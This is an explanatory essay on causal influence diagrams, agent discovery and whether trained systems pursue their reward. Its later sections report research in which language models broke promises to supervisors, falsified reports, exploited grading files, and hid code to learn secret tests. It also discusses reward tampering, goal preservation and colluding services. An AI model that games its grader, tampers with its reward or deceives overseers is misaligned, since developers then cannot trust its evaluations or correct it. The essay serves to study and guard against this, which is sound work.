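Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. An earlier definition counts a system as an agent if assuming it has a goal makes its behavior shorter to describe. Kenton and colleagues object that this definition depends only on what the system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent.

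Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on whether one includes the process that created it. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps switching it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, a reinforcement learning policy with frozen parameters generally won't adapt to a changed environment, but training in that environment would have produced a different policy. The agent is therefore the whole training process, and the finished policy gets its apparent goals from it.

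In a comment on Kenton and colleagues' forum post, Everitt applies the same reasoning to a spinal reflex, which would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. He suggests the term "proper agents" for systems such as people, who can adapt without evolving again.

### Mechanism nodes and the mouse

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right ($D$), but the floor is icy. With probability 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. Its final position is $X$. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse's utility $U$ is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 otherwise, so the diagram is $D \to X \to U$.

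A mechanism node stands for the rule that determines another variable. Here $\tilde D$ is the mouse's policy, $\tilde X$ is the rule for slipping, and $\tilde U$ is the rule for where the cheese goes. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the last two.

| Chance of reaching the chosen side | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese after going right | Chance of cheese after going left | Best choice |
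|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

A mouse that knows about these changes adapts to both, which gives the arrows $\tilde X \to \tilde D$ and $\tilde U \to \tilde D$. The mouse can find out about a change by experience, so the experimenter applies the new rule over many rounds until the mouse has finished learning. Moving the mouse by hand in a single round changes $X$ but not $\tilde X$, and the mouse has no chance to adapt.

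A further test separates what the mouse wants from what helps it get there. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse has no reason to adapt to how slippery the floor is. This shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanism nodes "terminal" if it remains under this kind of test but disappears once the decision no longer affects anything. The arrow from $\tilde U$ to $\tilde D$ is terminal, while the one from $\tilde X$ is not.

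The full procedure recovers a diagram from experiments in three steps:

1. For every pair of nodes, including mechanism nodes, hold all the other nodes fixed, change one of the pair and draw an arrow if the other responds.
2. Test which arrows between mechanism nodes are terminal.
3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow enters its mechanism node, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves it. Assign decisions and utilities to the same agent if terminal arrows connect them.

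Kenton and colleagues prove that this gives the correct diagram under five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and utilities form one connected group, separate from every other agent's.
- Agents respond optimally to every change in the rules and to one another.
- An agent that is indifferent between several policies always breaks the tie in the same way.
- Only decisions have mechanism nodes with incoming terminal arrows.
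- The experimenter can make each variable follow any deterministic rule.

The last assumption is plausible for a simulation but not for a person's opinions. Carey raised a more basic objection in the comments on the post. Someone has to separate variables from mechanisms before using the procedure, and he doubted that there is always a right answer about what counts as a policy. He thought the definition did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it in practice.

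Everitt replied that repeated interactions provide a natural way to draw the line. Suppose a gambler plays a slot machine twice, and the first payout affects how she plays the second time. If a modeler removes the first round from the diagram but keeps its influence, the diagram gains an arrow from the machine's payout rule to her policy. Everitt also thinks the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, whether or not anyone runs the algorithms. The experiments in the cases below are thought experiments.

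### Where the recommender's user model came from

The recommender that earns predicted clicks instead of actual clicks appeared to have no incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that its diagram leaves open how the developers obtained the click predictor. If they trained it on past clicks, as is common, then a change in how posts affect opinions would change the data, the predictor and finally the policy. With $\tilde O$ as the rule for how opinions respond to posts, $\tilde U$ as the rule for predicted clicks and $\tilde D$ as the policy, the path is

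$$\tilde O \to \tilde U \to \tilde D.$$

In the example with cat and panda posts, a predictor trained on records of whole sequences would expect 2.00 clicks from five panda posts and 0.97 from five cat posts, so the recommender would show pandas. If panda posts had never changed anyone's opinion, five of them would have averaged only 0.66 clicks in the records, and the recommender would show cats. It chooses pandas because they change people's opinions, although it never checks whether they have changed this user's opinion.

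To avoid this, Everitt and colleagues had suggested in *Agent Incentives* that developers train the predictor to estimate the clicks each post would receive if offered individually. In the example, this predictor would predict only 0.66 clicks from five panda posts, so the recommender would show cats. Farquhar and colleagues later interpreted the proposal as freezing a model of the user's preferences. The CID is the same whether or not developers follow the proposal.

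The theorem about missing paths still holds. If a moderator prevented one user's opinion from changing, the predictor trained on sequences would still predict 2.00 clicks, so the recommender would have no incentive to get around the moderator. It would be wrong to infer from this that the recommender does not exploit changes in opinion. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only if no arrow enters the mechanism node of any variable other than a decision. They consider this assumption reasonable in many cases and leave analysis of the other cases to future work.

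A frozen reward model trained on human ratings does not meet the condition either. If the raters had been better at noticing hidden faults, the reward model would have learned a different rule, and the inspection system would have learned a different policy.

Mechanism nodes also clarify what an agent knows about interruptions. Langlois and Everitt drew the agent's policy as an ordinary decision with an information link from the rule for changing its actions. A reader could take this to mean that the agent knows about each interruption in advance. Kenton and colleagues instead draw an arrow from that rule to the policy's mechanism node. The agent can then learn during training how people interrupt it, without knowing whether they will do so this time. A diagram of Q-learning, which did not tamper with the off switch in the experiments, would lack this arrow.

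### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, divide a system into two parts. The critic predicts the reward for each possible action, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Let $Q$ be the critic's list of predictions, $A$ the action, $S$ the resulting state and $R$ the reward. The actor's utility is the prediction for the action it took, $Y=Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W=-(R-Y)^2$, which is highest when that prediction is accurate.

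Suppose a news app chooses between an alarming headline and a calm one. The alarming headline makes a reader anxious with probability 0.8, and the calm one with probability 0.2. Anxious readers click with probability 0.9 and other readers with probability 0.1. An accurate critic predicts a click probability of 0.74 for the alarming headline and 0.26 for the calm one, so the actor chooses the alarming one.

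In a private communication in 2019, Paul Christiano questioned whether CIDs handle such systems reliably. A modeler might reasonably draw the critic as the only agent and treat the actor as an ordinary chance node. The critic's predictions then affect its utility only along $Q \to Y \to W$. Neither the reader's anxiety nor the click is on this path, so under the criterion, the critic has no incentive to influence them. Yet the app chooses headlines that make readers anxious because anxious readers click.

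The experiments show what is wrong with this diagram. If the calm headline became the one that made readers anxious, the critic would learn new predictions and the actor would switch headlines. If somebody then froze the critic's old predictions, the actor would go back to the alarming headline. The actor therefore adapts to the critic, and the critic adapts to the readers:

$$\tilde S \to \tilde Q \to \tilde A.$$

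So the actor is an agent too, with $Y$ as its utility.

| Agents in the diagram | Paths from each decision to the same agent's utility | Incentive on anxiety and clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Critic only | $Q \to Y \to W$ | None |
| Actor and critic | $A \to Y$ and $Q \to Y \to W$ | The one-agent criterion does not apply |
| One combined agent | $A \to S \to R$ | Yes, on both |

Drawing two agents corrects the diagram but does not settle whether there is an incentive to influence readers' anxiety. Applying the criterion to each agent separately still reveals no such incentive. The path through the mechanism nodes shows that the pair adapts to what makes readers anxious, but Kenton and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop a suitable definition of incentives for several agents. The combined agent does have the incentive, as expected. If it chose the alarming headline but readers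 were only as anxious as the calm one would have made them, expected clicks would fall from 0.74 to 0.26.

Kenton and colleagues called the combined diagram accurate without proving it. In their paper on collective agency, Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, after any change to the rules for $S$ or $R$, the combined agent chooses the same action as the actor and critic do together. The proof assumes that the critic predicts expected rewards exactly. If the critic underestimated the alarming headline's expected reward as 0.2, the actor would choose the calm headline and the combined diagram would be wrong. The combined diagram also has no node for the critic, so it cannot show what would happen if somebody tampered with the critic's predictions.

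### When a human and a robot look like one agent

The last step of the discovery procedure groups decisions by the utilities they serve. In CIRL, the human and the robot share every reward, so terminal arrows connect the reward to both of their policies. The procedure therefore assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues think the arrows are right but the grouping is wrong, because the procedure assumes that different agents have separate utilities, and in CIRL they don't.

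They suggest that a condition on memory might separate the two players. An agent that remembers what it knew and did can work out its decision rules in order, starting with the last. In CIRL, the human's best way to signal depends on how the robot interprets her signals, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how she signals. This circular dependence could be evidence that there are two agents.

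The number of agents affects how we should expect them to behave. Suppose a human and a robot are moving a sofa, and each chooses the stairs or the elevator. Both earn 2 if they meet at the elevator, 1 if they meet at the stairs and 0 if they go to different places. If each expects the other to take the stairs, neither gains by switching alone. A single agent controlling both would always choose the elevator. Jørgensen and colleagues use a game with these payoffs to show that a shared utility does not by itself turn two agents into one. If each player chose as though the other would adapt to its choice, both would go to the elevator, and one could model them as a single agent.

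The same assumption fails when a decision can help an agent only by changing someone else's policy. Suppose a landlord can fine a tenant after a noisy party but must give the money to charity. Once the party is over, the fine does the landlord no good, but a known policy of fining might have prevented the party. The procedure would label the fine and the landlord's sleep as chance variables instead of a decision and a utility. Kenton and colleagues leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

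### Drexler's AI services

The number of agents is even less clear in comprehensive AI services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) criticized the habit of imagining advanced AI as a single rational agent, an idea that began as an idealized model of human decision-makers. He focused instead on how research and development produces AI systems, what tasks they perform and what this makes possible, including the gradual automation of human work.

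In their 2019 comparison, Everitt and colleagues draw each service as a separate agent. One service might model the world, another make plans, and a third choose between those plans. Each service has limited resources, but together they can be very capable.

Checking each service separately could miss what they do together. The news app could consist of a forecasting service rewarded for predicting clicks accurately and a headline service rewarded for choosing the headline with the highest forecast. Neither would be rewarded for clicks themselves, but together they would choose headlines to get clicks. Drexler's framework also includes services that train other services, so one service's behavior can shape another's scoring rule. In that case, the diagram would not meet the condition for trusting graphical analysis.

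### When a collection acts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues argue that the safety of Drexler's approach depends on preventing unwanted collective agents. They treat a group as a collective agent if modeling it as a single rational, goal-directed agent correctly predicts what it does. This needs a detailed model of the members, a coarse model with one agent in place of the group, and two translations between them. The translation $\tau$ turns values of the detailed variables $V$ into values of the coarse variables $V^*$, and $\omega$ turns changes to the detailed rules into changes to the coarse ones. The coarse model is valid if, for every change $y$ that has a translation,

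$$P_{\text{detailed}}(\tau(V)\,;\,y) = P_{\text{coarse}}(V^*\,;\,\omega(y)).$$

On the left, the members respond to the change, and then the modeler summarizes the result. On the right, the modeler first translates the change, and then the single agent responds to the translated version. If the agents could reach several equilibria, both models must allow the same set of outcomes. The sofa example fails this test because the two players might meet at the stairs or the elevator, but a single agent would choose only the elevator.

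In the voting simulation described earlier, the test is guaranteed to work exactly if a country charges voters for their effect on others. That system chooses the pollution level that maximizes the sum of the citizens' utilities, and the sum has the same mathematical form as the utility in the country-level model. Other voting systems don't guarantee this, so the researchers had to measure how well the country-level model predicted the results.

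The definition needs a safeguard, because any system is perfectly rational if its utility is the same whatever happens. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behavior changes in response to at least some changes in the other rules. They prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent in a valid coarse model if three conditions hold:

- Every change to the rules of the coarse model has a counterpart in the detailed model.
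- The coarse model does not merge different inputs to the group's decision.
- Each member follows a fixed rule that stays the same whatever happens to the other rules.

A collection of services with permanently frozen policies could meet the last condition, but services that keep training on users' responses would not. This theorem therefore cannot rule out that the services still in training form a collective agent, though failing the condition does not show that they do.

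Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that such results could help show that the systems in a debate are not colluding. But debaters that train against each other keep adapting their policies, so the present theorem does not cover them during training. The framework also describes equilibria but not the learning that leads to them, and agents that learn at the same time can cycle through strategies without reaching one. Jørgensen and colleagues propose applying the framework to groups of language-model agents, but their examples are the actor and critic, small games and the voting simulation.

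## Whether trained systems follow the incentives in the diagram

In almost all the diagrams so far, an agent's utility is the reward its developers use in training. The comparisons therefore assume that a trained system acts as if it maximizes that reward.

In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defended this assumption using Dennett's intentional stance, which requires only that we can predict a system's behavior well by treating it as pursuing its reward. They thought this already worked for existing systems and would work better as systems became more advanced.

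The agent in the diagram must also know what situation it is in. Either somebody designed its algorithm for that situation, as with Q-learning and MDPs, or it learned about such situations in earlier training.

### When the learned goal differs from the reward

When Everitt and colleagues shared the paper on a forum, a reader objected that the goal inferred from a trained agent's behavior often differs from its training objective. They agreed that they should probably weaken their claim.

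Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a well-known example in which a video game agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. The diagram of its training has a path from the agent's moves through the coin to the reward, so the diagram allows an incentive on the coin. But the agent acts as if its utility were reaching the right-hand end, and no path to that utility passes through the coin.

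A mismatch like this can also undermine a reassuring result. Freezing a reward model removes every path from a system's answers to the feedback that trained the model, so the training diagram shows no incentive to influence that feedback. But suppose answers that pleased readers scored highly, and the system learned to seek its current reader's good opinion. Its answers can affect that opinion, so the system would have an incentive to influence its reader even though the training diagram was correct.

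### Reward as a training signal

In the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner objects to treating reward as a utility. A utility function measures how good each outcome is, whereas reward changes the system that receives it. For example, rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens the routines that led it to recognize trash, approach it and put it away. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake.

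A small calculation shows why this matters for incentive analysis. Take the agent described earlier that can earn 1 by doing its task or 5 by rewriting its reward function. Suppose it tampers with probability $p$, and a simple policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the log-odds of tampering, $\theta$, to raise the expected reward. With step size $\eta$, the expected change in one update is

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{tamper}}-R_{\text{task}}).$$

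The table uses a step size of 0.1.

| Chance of tampering at the start | Extra reward from tampering | Updates until the agent tampers half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | About 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4 | About 2.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.04 | About 2.5 million |
| 0 | 4 | Never |

Every row has the same diagram and the same optimal policy, but the rows differ in how soon training reaches that policy, if at all. Tampering becomes more common only slowly when the agent rarely tries it or gains little from it. The starting probability of tampering may be much higher for a language model that can read and reason about the code that scores it than for an agent that explores at random.

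Training can also spread behavior that does nothing to raise the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. Let $w$ be the factor by which an update multiplies an answer's probability, before rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1, and let $s$ be 1 if the answer has a certain trait and 0 otherwise. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

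$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[s]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,s)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}.$$

Training can increase flattery even when a model has no incentive to flatter. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and flattery appears in 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. The reward depends only on quality, so removing the flattery from an answer would not change its reward. But an update that doubles the odds of a good answer raises the share of answers with flattery from 50% to 60%.

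The study built a case of this kind with a small, fixed set of prompts and answers, then trained on it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. The equation tracked the trait closely across different starting rates and correlations. If no answer had the trait at the start, the trait could not spread.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how far the assumption holds for a large language model. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on what it believes its grader rewards, where the grader is the process that scores its outputs. When the grader rewards the behavior developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, so ordinary tests can't tell them apart.

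The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes a way to separate the two:

1. Train one copy of the model on several thousand invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In these, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. Train a second copy on documents that reverse the two preferences.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often each uses the first style.

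If the first copy uses the style the grader prefers more often, the model is following the grader's preferences. The documents have to describe a conflict between the grader's preferences and someone else's. Otherwise, a model trained to help users might adopt the grader's preferred style because it inferred that users liked it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Their choices changed much less when the conflict was among the other three parties. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other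 two.

The next experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model could complete a programming task only by promising a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then using it anyway.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
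| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any documents. Training on documents that described the grader as rewarding task completion therefore changed this rate little, while documents that described it as rewarding honesty changed the rate a great deal. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar pattern.

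The researchers also checked the method on models with known leanings. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained two models to cheat on programming tests. The preference for the grader's style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. The results were less reassuring for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. The base model already favored the grader, so changes in this preference during training are better evidence than its level at any one checkpoint.

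The result may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models were trained differently, so both results could be right, but a modeler can't assume that reinforcement learning always makes the grader's verdict a good choice of utility node.

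This test resembles the thought experiments in *Discovering Agents*, which change the rule that determines a variable and check whether a policy adapts. In those experiments, the system may need retraining under the new rule before it adapts. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior after reading about a new rule, without receiving any reward under it. This supports treating the trained model, and not just its training process, as an agent that pursues the grader's approval on these tasks.

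But the test measures how a model responds to the grader, not whether it tries to influence the grader. In CID terms, it is evidence of something like a response incentive on the grader's preferences. An instrumental control incentive needs separate evidence, because a model could follow those preferences closely without ever manipulating the grader.

### Models that exploit their graders

Some of that evidence comes from *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, in which researchers trained language models in four games with built-in flaws. One flaw let the model tamper with its reward, and another let it evaluate its own work. The other two involved a flawed measure of success and rules that applied only in certain contexts. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to. Like some of the experiments on misled human raters, these show that models can learn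 in training to use a path to reward that designers left open. Because the researchers built the flaws in, the games don't show how common such paths are in ordinary training.

Models also find routes that a designer might not have drawn. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2026 test by the evaluation organization METR, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests. In their own work, an o3 checkpoint found a grading file in its workspace and added irrelevant code because the file checked for it. The diagram for either case would need an information link from the grader to the model's decision. Without that link, the diagram understates what the model can do to raise its score, even if every path from decision to reward is correct.

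A model that exploits a grader isn't necessarily reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that it may have learned a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without any reasoning about reward. That habit might disappear in an unfamiliar environment, whereas a reward-seeker would look for a new exploit there. The incentive in the training diagram therefore predicts a reward-seeker's behavior much better than that of a model with a narrow habit.

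According to Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, current systems routinely take unintended actions to score well, such as training on test data or playing down problems with their work, but their misbehavior is still somewhat incoherent. A diagram that gives such a system one consistent utility may therefore predict its general tendencies but not what it does in a particular case.

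### Which training favors reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to use measurements to test arguments about whether trained systems follow the incentives in a diagram. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and checks it on several training pipelines. When a CID shows that an agent might gain by tampering, measurements of this kind could show whether training is making tampering more common.

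*Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to study when training favors reward-seeking, and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. As a rough illustration, suppose a system trains for 10,000 episodes in one environment. A habit that works only there can be reinforced in all 10,000. If developers instead spread the episodes evenly over 1,000 environments, a habit that works in only one of them can be reinforced in just ten episodes, while working out what the grader rewards can still be reinforced in all 10,000.

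In the toy model, the less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be for reward-seeking to take over. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. We can't infer from a toy model how much variety this would take in a real system.

If this hypothesis is right, the 2019 assumption should hold better for general-purpose models than for an agent trained on one game, such as the one that ran right after training where the coin never moved. Everitt and colleagues' expectation about more advanced systems would then be partly correct, but the reason would be broad training as well as greater ability.

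Even then, it may be unclear which variable should be the utility. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would do about equally well in training. Suppose a rater's verdict $J$ determines the stored reward $R$, which in turn determines the system's updated parameters $\theta'$:

$$A \to J \to R \to \theta'.$$

A system whose goal is a high stored reward has an incentive to edit that reward if it finds a way, while a system whose only goal is a good verdict does not. A third system might aim to control its future parameters, for instance to preserve its present goals, and could have an incentive to influence the verdict, the stored reward and the parameters. As long as an honest verdict is the only way to influence the stored reward and the parameters, all three systems may submit the same work. Højmark and colleagues' test doesn't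 distinguish them either, since it counts a model as reward-seeking whether the model values the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

Redwood Research considers it far from certain that any such motive will arise. Developers can reduce the pressure toward it with inoculation prompting, telling the model during training that an exploit is acceptable there. The model can then use the exploit to score well without learning to disregard what people want. The causal paths to the reward stay the same, so a diagram of the training set-up would not show this difference either.

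### Practical limits of incentive analysis

Even if the modeler has chosen the right utility, a path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible, not how strong it is. Carey's graphical criteria for diagrams with one decision are complete, so they already rule out every incentive that can be ruled out from the arrows alone.

The same diagram can represent a strong incentive or a weak one, but the difference matters in practice. In the earlier calculation, cutting the gain from tampering from 4 to 0.04 delayed the behavior a hundredfold. A developer who stops training after 100,000 updates would see tampering with the larger gain but probably not with the smaller one.

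To calculate that strength, a designer needs a quantitative causal model, and designers rarely have one. For a recommender, the model would have to specify how posts change opinions and how opinions change clicks. Ruling out an incentive requires less detail, but the designer must still be confident that the diagram isn't missing a path, which is hard when the system can run code and search its own workspace.

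Some of the definitions also depend on counterfactuals that no data can settle. Carey reports this criticism of instrumental control incentives. Developers can partly get around the problem for a language model by giving identical copies the same prompt and random numbers, changing one input, and seeing what each copy does. But they can't find out how a person who has read one answer would have reacted to another. Højmark and colleagues avoid the difficulty by comparing average behavior under two sets of documents, but this measures how a model responds to a change of rule, not how much it gains through a particular variable.

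In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt published a theorem that partly helps with the missing causal model. They proved that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. If the agent is perfectly optimal, one can recover the exact model from its decisions.

Carey's lawn example shows how an agent's decisions can reveal the direction of a causal arrow, which here runs from sprinkler to grass. An agent sees healthy grass and guesses whether the sprinkler is on. A correct guess of "on" earns a reward of 1, and a correct guess of "off" earns 1.2. Normally, healthy grass means a 90% chance that the sprinkler is on, so "on" has the higher expected reward, 0.9 against 0.12. If the agent knows that a gardener has transplanted the grass, the chance is only 50%, and "off" is better,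 0.6 against 0.5. If the arrow ran from grass to sprinkler instead, the chance would stay at 90% and the agent would guess "on" both times. An agent that switches its guess has therefore taken account of the arrow's direction.

The result suggests that designers could get some of the causal knowledge they lack from a sufficiently robust AI system, but they would have to observe its choices under many interventions, including some they can't carry out on people. The theorem assumes that the system performs well under all those interventions, which real systems may not do. Because it takes the agent's utility as given, the theorem can't show whether training has made reward the system's goal.

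The 2024 proof is also limited to tasks such as classification, where the agent's decision affects its utility directly and not by changing other variables. An instrumental control incentive requires a path through another variable, so the proof leaves out cases relevant to safety analysis, in which an agent could gain by manipulating people or tampering with its feedback.
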